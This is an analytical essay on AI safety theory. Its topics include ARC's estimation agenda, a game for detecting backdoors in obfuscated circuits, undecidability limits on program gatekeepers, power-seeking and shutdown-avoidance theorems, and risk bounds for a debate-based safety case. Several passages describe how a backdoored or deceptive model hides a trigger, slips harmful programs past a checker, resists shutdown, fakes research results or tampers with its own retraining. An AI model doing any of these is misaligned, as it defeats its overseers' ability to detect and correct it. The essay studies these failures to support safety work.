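The theorems also guarantee accuracy only on average over the weights, so an adversary who knew the estimator could choose weights that make it inaccurate. ARC got a proof and a fast algorithm by moving from all networks to random ones, but it gave up any guarantee for the models that developers deploy.

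### How advice might close the gap

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. In the inductive step, an algorithm would update the advice after every training step so that the advice always identifies the correlations the estimator needs to track. In one version of the principle, this algorithm is given the same random choices as the training process and about the same running time, so training would take about twice as much computation.

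The advice might describe a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. This would turn a worst-case problem into an average-case one. For example, AlphaZero learned board games without a training set, so in principle a short program and a random seed specify all its weights. But running that program means repeating the whole training run, so the advice might also include longer programs that run faster.

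ARC does not think the idea works exactly as stated. If a network begins by computing a one-way function of its own weights, describing the output may be more useful than describing the weights. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, ARC does not yet fully understand any nontrivial problem of this type, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, directed readers to a critique by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the difficulty that an explanation of limited length must omit most details. It must include any scheming by the model, even though scheming may add nothing to the model's performance, while leaving out countless other details that also add nothing. A commenter who had returned to ARC wrote in 2026 that its answers to most such questions had become much clearer and bolder, though not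 necessarily more comforting.

### Can a model hide its structure?

Cryptography gives ARC a reason to collect advice during training instead of analysing the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, and obfuscation might hide a model's structure from every efficient analysis.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this risk with a game about backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally except on a secret trigger, much as a deceptive model might cooperate until it notices that training is over. The game has four steps:

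1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function $f$ from a given class.
2. A trigger $x^*$ is a random draw from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a function $f^*$ from the same class that differs from $f$ at $x^*$, but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and must say which.

The random trigger is an essential assumption. An attacker who could choose the trigger could easily insert a backdoor that nobody can detect.

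In the table, $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The table's results on efficient defence all require $\varepsilon$ to be small enough.

| Class of functions | Further assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any class | The defender has unlimited computing power | The best defender fails with probability proportional to $d\varepsilon$, up to one half |
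| Any class that is efficiently learnable from examples | None | An efficient defence exists |
| A special class built from a random oracle | The random oracle model | An efficient defence exists, although efficient learning is impossible |
| Decision trees of polynomial size | Inputs are uniformly random | A defence takes about as long as running one tree |
| All circuits of polynomial size | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | No efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing |

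In the first two rows, the defender uses the suspect function to label some random inputs, learns a new function from those labeled inputs, and compares the two functions on the suspicious input. The sample must be small enough that it probably contains no input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. If $d$ is 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the proof gives a success rate of about 98.5%.

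The defence for decision trees uses the function's internal structure. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than 0.1% of random inputs need more than 20 checks to reach a leaf.

Now suppose $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-50}$. The two trees give different answers on every input that follows the same two paths as the trigger, and those inputs are rare enough only if the two paths together contain at least 50 questions. The trigger is random, so its path in the original tree is almost always at most 20 questions long. Its path in the backdoored tree must then be at least 30 questions long, and a defender can detect the backdoor by measuring that path's length.

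For general circuits, the attacker starts with an obfuscated program that uses a secret key to give every input a random-looking bit. The backdoored version contains the wrong bit for a trigger input $x^*$ and an altered key that reveals nothing about the correct bit there. Obfuscation hides the change, and the defender can't tell whether the bit at $x^*$ is right, even with the complete program and the trigger.

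Worst-case analysis of finished programs is therefore hopeless if the two cryptographic assumptions hold. Christiano and colleagues think that ordinary training is unlikely to produce this particular construction, but that a trained network could well be obfuscated in a looser sense.

They also point out that a defender who had seen the original key could easily detect the trigger. ARC hopes that developers who watch the whole training process will have a similar advantage. This approach assumes that the analyst can see more, instead of making an assumption about what the model is like. It does not help an auditor who receives only the finished weights. The 2024 paper doesn't prove that watching training is enough, and calls for research on games in which the defender learns how the attacker built the function.

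The successful defences may not work against deceptive models, because the cue that such a model responds to is not chosen at random. A defence based on learning has a further weakness, since a similar learning process may have produced the deception.

### The case for using facts about learning

Critics of the worst-case approach would rather build theory on how networks actually learn. If training never produces an obfuscated circuit, developers need not worry about the theorem on circuits, and the result on random MLPs shows how much a suitable assumption about the weights can achieve. A commenter on Christiano's 2021 essay argued that alignment researchers are far too reluctant to add assumptions. The commenter would accept, for instance, that a model is very unlikely to make one specific disastrous misprediction, an assumption researchers can test with experiments on trained models.

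Others object that real networks would not learn to simulate physics at a low level or deduce theorems from axioms, as the networks in Christiano's stories do. He expects powerful models to do similar things as part of more complicated reasoning, and doubts that a safety method that fails in the simple case would work in the complicated one. That is a good reason to test methods on simple cases, but it doesn't show that training would ever produce the dangerous cases.

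Christiano has since moved closer to his critics. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he writes that he used to underrate scientific understanding and that it should now be the large majority of alignment work. But he sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he worries that they would fail together. If very capable models learn to pursue whatever is rewarded in training, however developers set up that training, no method that relies on shaping generalization will work. A commenter doubted there was much science to build on, describing current practice as mostly reinforcement learning with rewards that developers adjust by hand.

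Facts about how current models learn may not hold for the next model, and worst-case guarantees for arbitrary programs may be impossible. Assuming the worst only among models that training could plausibly produce seems more promising. Experiments can be used to find out which models those are, and the theory no longer has to handle any kind of structure that experiments rule out.

### ARC's bets in 2026

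Christiano made ARC's assumptions more explicit when he returned as executive director. *Returning to ARC* describes two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds.

Christiano estimates a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Counting smaller benefits too, he thinks ARC's work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. In a November podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he judged that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. By then he had joined OpenAI's nonprofit board, as he announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI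 board* (Christiano, 2026).

ARC's 2026 publications include methods for estimating averages of random products, as well as the work on random MLPs. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites outsiders to improve on the MLP estimator, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds. These projects concern random objects, so they provide little evidence on the second bet. If ARC's approach is going to fail, Christiano expects a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months of his return, which runs into 2027. An estimator that matched sampling on small trained networks, such as those in *AlgZoo*, would be much stronger evidence that the approach can work.

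## Does the trade run the other way for negative results?

Most of the theorems so far show that some method works if certain assumptions hold. Other theorems show that no method can work, and adding assumptions affects them in the opposite way.

The positive claim "this method certifies every system in class C" becomes stronger as C grows, while the negative claim "no method certifies every system in class C" becomes stronger as C shrinks. If no method certifies every system in a small class, then no method certifies every system in a larger class that contains it. But an impossibility result for the larger class leaves open whether some method works for the smaller one.

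Assuming more about a system narrows the class of systems a theorem covers. A method can exploit the added assumptions, which makes positive theorems easier to prove and negative theorems harder. An impossibility proof for a narrow class of programs is stronger than the same proof for all programs, even though the latter sounds more sweeping.

A negative result is also stronger when the goal it rules out is easier to reach. For example, "no method does better than guessing" is a stronger claim than "no method is always right", because a method that is always right also beats guessing.

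### No algorithm decides safety for every program

Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties of what a program does, such as never producing a harmful output. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's description, such as having at most 100 internal states, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*.

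The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. For any program M, one can write a second program that runs M in isolation and does something harmful if M stops. The second program is unsafe exactly when M stops, so a perfect safety checker could decide whether M stops. No algorithm can do that for every M, so there is no perfect safety checker.

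Undecidability arises only for infinite classes of programs, so it does not make any particular program impossible to check. For a single program, either the algorithm that always answers "safe" or the one that always answers "unsafe" is correct. Likewise, every finite list of programs has a correct table of answers, even if nobody knows how to fill it in.

### What a finite rulebook can certify

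The more recent *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes the obstacle in more detail. In its setup, an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper decides which ones may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Every verdict needs a certificate, meaning evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every compliant program? |
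|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Running a program until it performs the operation proves that it breaks the first rule, but no finite run shows that a program will never perform it. Under the second rule, one run may publish a line that the other has not published yet, and no finite wait shows that the other never will. Under the third, an unanswered request might still get an answer, and a program that has answered every request so far might fail on the next.

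One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a gatekeeper who could certify it would have settled a famous open problem.

Every rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program also fails to certify some safe program about as long as the rulebook. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety under the rulebook and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the rulebook certified the program, the search would succeed and the program would be unsafe. Since the rulebook never certifies an unsafe program, the search never succeeds and the program is safe.

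A time limit makes all three rules decidable, because the gatekeeper can run each program for the permitted $T$ steps. But a checker that is always right must spend close to $T$ steps on some program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so a checker that answers well before the limit gets this program wrong.

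Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs with between 4 and 24 instructions, and about 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but running them for 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. These figures are not reassuring if a model is trying to get a harmful program past the gatekeeper, because its programs would not be random.

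Even then, the gatekeeper can stay safe by rejecting every program it cannot certify. The theorem rules out a gatekeeper that is both sound and complete, but a sound one is still possible, and it only has to admit the programs its users need. The eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel, works this way and rejects some safe programs as a result.

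This caution can exclude many safe models. In one of Pérez-Acle's experiments, the gatekeeper admitted only models in which the forbidden operation did not appear at all. This rule admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

### Machines built to halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) responds to Rice's theorem by restricting the class of machines. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation on each input and then stops. If every input has $L$ bits, a checker can run the network on all $2^L$ inputs and judge every output, so alignment is decidable.

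Nobody could carry out this check on a language model, because a prompt of 1,000 tokens at 16 bits each has 16,000 bits, which allows about $10^{4816}$ different prompts. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest judging each output as the network produces it, and replacing it with a harmless one if it is bad. This requires a program that can recognize bad outputs, and they accept that defining such a program is the main difficulty.

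Safety is still undecidable for programs that always halt, unless their input size is also limited. Suppose a program accepts any whole number $n$, runs M for $n$ steps, and does something harmful if M has stopped by then. The program halts on every input, but it is safe on all of them only if M never stops, so deciding whether it is safe would require solving the halting problem.

In an earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo and colleagues point out that putting a language model in a loop, as developers do to build an agent, can remove the guarantee that it halts. A counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of steps restores the guarantee. They add that a system can still be misaligned even if its alignment is decidable.

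Gumbau Mezquita replies that checking one finite system is not enough if the system can rewrite itself. The guarantee must then cover whatever the system becomes, and no algorithm can determine for every self-modifying program whether its next change will preserve safety. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can be certified to remain safe.

This argument enlarges the class again, from one network to every possible series of modifications. Developers could instead reject any change that comes without a proof of safety. The theorem does not rule this out, but the system could then miss many useful changes, just as the gatekeeper's users miss many safe programs.

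### The power-seeking theorem

The second kind of negative result concerns what agents tend to do. Many researchers expect capable agents to resist shutdown, because an agent can achieve few goals once it is switched off. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published 2021) proves a version of this idea.

The theorem covers finite environments in which the agent always knows the current state. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. The rewards in any reward function can be reassigned among the states in different ways. In the theorem, "most" reward functions favour action $a$ over action $b$ if, whatever the starting function, at least as many of these reassignments favour $a$ as favour $b$.

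Suppose the possible futures after $a$ include a copy of those after $b$, meaning that swapping some pairs of states would turn the futures after $b$ into some of those after $a$. Suppose also that the agent can reach the states in these futures only by taking one of these two actions. Then most reward functions favour $a$. A related theorem shows that if agents maximize their average reward over unlimited time, most reward functions lead them to avoid ending up in any particular state that they could never leave, provided there are others to choose from. Shutdown is usually such a state in these models.

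The smallest example with a clear majority has three outcomes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses a simplified version of Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes.

| Reward for death | Reward for the cherry | Reward for the apple | Best choice |
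|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Die |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Die |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survive |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survive |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survive |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survive |

Survival is best in four of the six cases. Swapping death's reward with the cherry's turns each case that favours death into one that favours survival, and so does swapping it with the apple's. With a single fruit, death and survival would each be best in half the cases. With 1,000 fruits and no equal rewards, death would be best in only one case in 1,001.

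Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average reward an optimal agent can get from it, across a range of reward functions. Suppose rewards are independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which it can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

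### Thorstad's criticism

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports the usual argument for existential risk. That argument requires agents to pursue power so far that they permanently disempower humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he points out that money would help with many of a person's goals, but most people would not rob a bank to get it.

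One objection is that the theorem concerns a different kind of power. Having more options helps an agent achieve whatever goal it has, which may be to help people. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Another objection uses an environment that Thorstad calls Dreamland, in which designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. In the Pac-Man example, replacing death with eight harmless states would make one of them the best outcome in 80% of cases.

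This leaves a defender of the theorem with two options. One is to accept that agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers have an easy way to make them safe. The other is to say that a sensible agent would treat all the harmless states as one, but then the number of states in a model is a poor guide to what agents prefer. The second option seems more plausible, but it also weakens the original argument about shutdown. A defender could still argue that an active agent can bring about far more outcomes that really differ, but this is a claim about what agents value, and the theorem does not establish it.

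Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, so its behaviour under reassigned rewards is irrelevant. A decent person isn't likely to rob an old lady just because most reassignments of their values would favour robbing her over helping her. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad called the underlying problem "designer neutrality", because the theorems assume almost nothing about what designers do.

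Turner and colleagues had acknowledged part of this. They noted that counting all reassignments equally ignores that some are more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They added that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad's evidence that advanced agents would have better values is weaker than the criticism of the theorem. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. A model's answer to a hypothetical is weak evidence of how it would act as an agent with real power.

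### Dropping optimality

Real agents are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli looked for a weaker assumption. They considered any procedure that chooses an outcome based on an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from death to survival if a fixed rearrangement turns every setting that favours death into one that favours survival. If there are $n$ such rearrangements, and different rearrangements never produce the same setting, then at least $n$ times as many settings favour survival as favour death. In the Pac-Man example, $n$ is 2.

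This covers many procedures that are not optimal, including some that learn by trial and error. It excludes a procedure that chooses death whatever its settings, and some weak learning algorithms. For example, an early algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the reward could not direct it elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable, because people want to be able to train them for many different tasks.

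Turner has since described the focus on optimal policies as misleading for alignment, and considers the later paper more likely to apply to realistic agents. That paper cites Turner's argument that reward changes a model during training but does not necessarily become the model's goal. As Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge, the step from a reward function to a trained agent's goals is therefore speculation.

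### Which assumption does the work?

The second paper drops the optimality assumption and still finds the same tendency, so the result depends less on optimality than the first paper's title suggests. Both versions depend on what the settings describe and on counting them equally.

In another case from Montezuma's Revenge, the same counting argument gives opposite predictions depending on what the settings describe. The player has five possible first moves, and Turner and Tadepalli suppose that all but one lead to death. If the settings describe rewards for moves, a fatal move has the highest reward in four cases out of five, so most settings lead to death. If they describe rewards for final outcomes, most settings lead to survival, because a living player can reach many more outcomes.

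Equal counting matters because a claim about most reward functions may not hold for the ones developers choose. In the Pac-Man table, two reward functions favour death and four favour survival. Suppose developers are ten times as likely to end up with each of the first two as with each of the other four. The agent then chooses death with probability 20/24, or about 83%. If death stands for accepting shutdown, the developers want this result.

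Predicting how real agents behave requires knowing which goals training tends to produce. Neither theorem provides this knowledge, and assuming less about the agent does not make up for the gap. Researchers can study which goals training produces by training models in varied ways and testing whether the models resist shutdown.

### Two questions to ask of a negative result

A reader can judge whether any negative result is relevant by checking whether the class of systems it covers includes the one at hand, and whether anyone needs to achieve the goal it rules out.

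Suppose a company lets an AI agent write scripts and stops each script after ten minutes. Rice's theorem does not apply, because it covers programs with no limit on their running time. Pérez-Acle's theorem on time limits does apply, and rules out a checker that is always right and always much faster than running the script. The company should give up any plan to replace its test runs with such a checker, but the theorem is not an obstacle if the company is willing to run every script in isolation first or to reject some harmless ones.

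The lower bound Li and colleagues proved for debate is strong on both questions. It applies to any checker that can learn about human judgment only through queries, and it rules out what developers want, which is reliable answers from a small number of queries. The result on obfuscated backdoors rules out even doing noticeably better than guessing, but the class of circuits it covers includes some that training may never produce.

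The power-seeking theorems give no reason to think that the agent's goals are typical of the class of reassigned rewards. It is also unclear whether avoiding shutdown in the model amounts to the kind of power-seeking that people fear.

A negative result about a very large class can still help designers by showing which assumptions they need. For example, anyone who offers a perfect safety checker for arbitrary programs must be relying on some restriction, such as a time limit or a fixed input size, and a buyer should ask what it is.

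## How should a conditional theorem enter a decision about a real system?

A conditional theorem bounds the risk from an AI system only if the theorem's assumption is true. Anyone deciding whether to use the system needs a bound on the total risk, which also depends on how likely the assumption is to be false and what happens if it is.

### From a conditional bound to a total risk

Suppose a theorem shows that the probability of harm is at most $b$ if assumption $A$ holds. The total probability of harm is

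$$P(\text{harm}) = P(A)\,P(\text{harm} \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{not } A).$$

The theorem limits $P(\text{harm} \mid A)$ to $b$. It gives no information about $P(\text{harm} \mid \text{not } A)$, which could be as high as 1. Therefore

$$P(\text{harm}) \leq P(A)\,b + P(\text{not } A).$$

The table applies this inequality to two theorems about the same system.

| | Weak assumption, loose bound | Strong assumption, sharp bound |
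|---|---|---|
| Probability that the assumption holds | 99% | 80% |
| Bound on harm if it holds | 30% | 0.1% |
| Contribution if it holds | 29.7% | 0.08% |
| Contribution if it fails | 1% | 20% |
| Limit on total risk | 30.7% | about 20.1% |

The second theorem gives the lower limit, even though its assumption is only 80% likely to be true. Its limit stays lower as long as that probability is above about 69%.

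Neither theorem can certify a risk of 1%. The first can never do so because the limit cannot fall below $b$, and the second could do so only if its assumption were at least 99.1% likely.

If the strong assumption implies the weak one, a developer can use both theorems together. The strong assumption holds with probability 80%, only the weak one with probability 19%, and neither with probability 1%. The limit on the total risk is then

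$$0.80 \times 0.001 + 0.19 \times 0.3 + 0.01 \approx 6.8\%.$$

This is about a third of the better single limit. It requires the loose bound to hold in every situation where the weak assumption is true, not just on average across those situations. Proving a bound for each of several nested assumptions can therefore help a decision maker more than proving a bound for only one.

### When the assumption is only nearly true

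The inequality counts every failure of $A$ as harm, which is often too pessimistic. If a failure of the strong assumption led to harm only 5% of the time, the second theorem's limit would drop from 20.1% to about 1.1%. But the 5% figure would have to come from evidence outside the theorem.

The probability of $A$ may also be little more than a guess. Nobody has a track record for estimating how often future models will hide what they know. A developer can instead work out how likely $A$ must be to justify going ahead, say 99.1%, and ask whether anyone can defend that figure.

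Idealizations raise a more basic problem. Real people's errors are never exactly independent, so an assumption of exact independence has probability zero, and the inequality gives a useless limit of 100%. What matters then is how quickly the bound worsens as reality departs from the assumption. Let $\delta$ be the size of the departure, and suppose a theorist proves a bound $b(\delta)$ that rises with $\delta$. For any cutoff $t$,

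$$P(\text{harm}) \leq b(t) + P(\delta > t).$$

Suppose a developer is 99.5% confident that $\delta$ is at most 0.0004. If $b(\delta) = 0.001 + 10\delta$, the limit on risk is 1%. If $b(\delta) = 0.001 + 1000\delta$, it is about 41%. Both theorems limit the risk to 0.1% in the ideal case, where $\delta = 0$, so that figure alone would not help the developer choose between them.

In comments on the forum version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Geoffrey Irving argued that a false theory can still be useful if people know where it applies, as with Newtonian physics. The limits of Newtonian physics began to show long before anyone had relativity or quantum theory to replace it. In the same discussion, Wei Dai doubted that people can say where their philosophical theories apply, and warned that relying on a flawed theory could be disastrous if an adversary looks for the cases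 where it fails. Irving's approach therefore works best if the system can decline questions outside the tested range and nobody has to answer them anyway.

### Manski's law of decreasing credibility

Economists face a similar choice when they predict the effects of a policy from incomplete data. Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, states the tradeoff as a law: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." For nested assumptions, this follows from the definition of strength. But the law does not determine how quickly credibility falls, and in the example above the choice depended on whether it fell below 69%.

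Manski's main tool is partial identification, which uses data and defensible assumptions to narrow a quantity to a range. Suppose a developer asks experts to check a sample of a model's answers for harmful advice. They can judge 80% of the answers, and 5% of those are harmful. The rest are too technical for them.

| Assumption about the unjudged answers | Share of all answers that are harmful |
|---|---|
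| None | 4% to 24% |
| Their harmful share is 0 to 10 percentage points higher than that of the judged answers | 5% to 7% |
| Their harmful share is the same | 5% |

The first range is 20 points wide because 20% of the answers are unjudged. Its upper end counts every unjudged answer as harmful, following the same reasoning as the risk inequality. Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that a larger sample does not solve this kind of problem, because it also adds more missing data. The developer needs experts who can judge the technical answers.

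The second row is what *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls a bounded-variation assumption. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) applies a similar idea to statistical independence, relaxing the assumption step by step until it is dropped entirely. If exact independence is contradicted, researchers can find the smallest relaxation consistent with the data.

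Critics object that ranges based on weak assumptions are often too wide to use. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), worst-case ranges for the average effect of a treatment often include zero, so they cannot show whether the treatment helps or harms. In the 1950s, the statistician William Cochran considered such ranges for surveys with missing answers, then gave them up because they were too wide.

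A wide range can still guide a decision. Manski recommends the minimax-regret criterion, which picks the option whose worst shortfall from the best possible choice is smallest. Suppose each answer brings a benefit of 1 and each harmful answer also does damage of 10. If 4% to 24% of answers are harmful, using the model would be between 0.6 better and 1.4 worse per answer than not using it. Minimax regret therefore favours not using it. With the range of 5% to 7%, using it is better throughout.

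The developer can also work backwards from the decision. Using the model is worthwhile if at most 10% of all answers are harmful, which is true if at most 30% of the unjudged answers are. That assumption is enough to justify using the model, and it is much weaker than the 15% limit in the table's second row.

Manski thinks analysts often make strong assumptions because their audiences want a single number. In March 2010, the US Congressional Budget Office predicted that a health care law would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years and gave no range. For the decade after that, it predicted a broad range and stressed the uncertainty. An AI developer who quotes a theorem's bound without saying how likely the theorem's assumption is to hold would be making the same mistake as the office did with its $138 billion figure.

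### Levins on generality, realism and precision

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins argued that no manageable model can maximize generality, realism and precision at once. A detailed model of one fishery may predict next year's catch well but apply nowhere else. Simple equations for predators and prey give exact results for many species but leave out most of what affects real animals. Levins preferred models that are general and realistic but predict only whether a quantity will rise or fall.

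Realism and logical weakness are different properties of an assumption. For example, assuming that a network's weights are random lets theorists prove precise results about a wide range of networks, but it is unrealistic for trained ones.

Since every model contains false simplifications, Levins proposed studying a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If they all give the same result, the result probably does not depend on the details of any one model.

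Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized this argument in 1993. If one of the models is known to be true, a result they all share must also be true. But if all of them may be false, their agreement is not evidence about the world, and it may come from an assumption they share. Michael Weisberg later defended a more modest use of the method, in which researchers compare models to identify the common feature that produces a result, then check whether a real system has that feature.

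The theorems on AI debate illustrate the objection. Several show that an honest debater can win with few human judgments, under different assumptions about whether people's answers are fixed or random and whether the debaters have unlimited computing power. But they all assume that people answer the small questions correctly. Their agreement is not evidence for that assumption, though it suggests testing it first.

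### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines how a theorem could support a real deployment. In its hypothetical example, an AI agent does research for an AI company in a datacentre with no outside connection. It works for about 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. One of the main dangers is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

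The developers train the agent through debate and keep training it while they use it. They then argue that it makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases and that so few mistakes cannot cause a disaster. The table lists the argument's main assumptions.

| What must be true | Planned evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Good debaters exist that need only realistic amounts of computation | Proof | Theorem, but the bound on Bob's computation is practical only with few subclaims per step |
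| Training can find them in reasonable time | Theory | Weak, because the known results cover much simpler games |
| Neither debater avoids good strategies to keep training from reinforcing them | Estimates of what more exploration would gain | Open, with no reliable method |
| Debate gives the same answers as checking the whole argument would | Proof | Theorem for stable arguments, under further assumptions |
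| Most useful arguments are stable | None given | Open, and needed for usefulness rather than safety |
| Checking the whole argument would reveal the truth | Theoretical arguments | Open |
| Human judges make few systematic errors | Trial debates and questions with known answers | Empirical, with little evidence so far |
| The AI model that stands in for human judges imitates them accurately | Tests of its ability to deceive | Empirical |
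| The error rate does not rise during use | Continued training and checks of the set-up | Partly empirical |
| A small number of errors cannot cause a disaster | Threat modelling and a calculation | Mostly expert judgement |

Theorems support only two of the ten rows. If we leave out stability, safety depends on nine assumptions. If each is 95% likely and they are independent, the chance that all nine hold is only about 63%. To keep the chance that any of them fails below 1% without assuming independence, the developers would need each assumption to be about 99.9% likely. A sharper theorem about debate would barely change this.

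The last row also shows why a low average error rate may not be enough. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of its actions are bad on average, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions in one run. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in a run is below one in a million. But an agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and takes only bad actions in the hundredth has the same average error rate, and its sabotage succeeds in one run out of 100. The developers would rely on frequent retraining during each run to prevent this.

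### Criticism of the safety case

Satisfying the exploration assumption may be nearly as hard as aligning the AI. In a comment on the forum version, one reader argued that satisfying it fully means getting the AI to reveal any knowledge that people could verify. If that is no easier than alignment, the theorem resembles a proof that a signature scheme is secure if nobody can forge its signatures. The sketch's defence is that missed reward is easier to define and measure than scheming, so researchers at least have a clearer problem to work on.

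In the same discussion, one of the sketch's authors agreed that its weakest part was the claim about tolerating a few errors. The agent might persuade people to change the set-up, or interfere with its own retraining. The author said the team had spent less time on this claim because they hoped to extend the argument to settings where a single error can be disastrous.

Human judgment is another weak point. The sketch restricts the agent to questions about AI research, partly because its authors expect people to be less biased there. But Irving, one of those authors, has since pointed out that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. This bias would affect the kind of research that developers most want to automate.

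A debate can also do harm when its verdict is correct. Suppose two AI models debate whether a bridge is unsafe, and the one that correctly says it is unsafe wins. The winner may have chosen its evidence to suggest that neglected maintenance was to blame, which nobody had asked about. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show that in doubly-efficient debate, a debater can slant its statements too slightly for its opponent to challenge any one of them and still convey a lot of extra information over many rounds. As a remedy, they propose letting the opponent challenge a persistent slant across many rounds, though this gives the judge more work.

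This result does not contradict the theorems on debate, which limit only the probability of a wrong verdict. A developer who uses such a theorem in the risk inequality must add the probability $c$ of harm despite a correct verdict. The limit then becomes

$$P(\text{harm}) \leq P(A)(b + c) + P(\text{not } A).$$

The theorem gives no value for $c$. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can influence the judge in this way, but not how often real models would do so or how much harm would result.

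Safety engineers have criticized AI safety cases more generally. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026) argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term from industries such as aerospace without enough of the practice behind it. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers reduced the risks at every stage of development, and passing tests before release is only one part of the argument. AI safety cases tend to focus on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues warn that such a case can become "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already made.

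The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because its argument starts with how developers train the agent. But it takes the pre-trained model as given and leaves out earlier choices, such as which data to use. A theorem could add to the danger of paper safety if readers assume from the proof's rigour that the other claims are equally well supported.

### Combining arguments with different assumptions

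According to the sketch, several independent arguments could make a decent safety case even if each has flaws. For example, developers could add tests that tempt the model to misbehave, or a study of its internal workings. Combining arguments this way resembles hybrid encryption, which stays secure as long as either of its two schemes does.

Suppose each of two arguments would be enough to establish safety, and each has a 20% chance of resting on a false assumption. If the failures are independent, the probability that both arguments fail is 4%. But suppose there is a 10% chance of a common problem that defeats both, such as a model that recognizes tests and behaves well in them. If each argument's total chance of failure is still 20%, the probability that both fail is about 11%. A third argument with the same weakness lowers this only to about 10%, and adding more such arguments can't lower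 it below 10%.

If two arguments each have a 20% chance of failing, the probability that both fail could be anywhere from 0 to 20%, depending on how the failures are related. Developers who want to claim 4% therefore need evidence that the failures are independent, as well as evidence for each argument. Manski traces bounds of this type to work by the logician George Boole in 1854 and the mathematician Maurice Fréchet in 1951.

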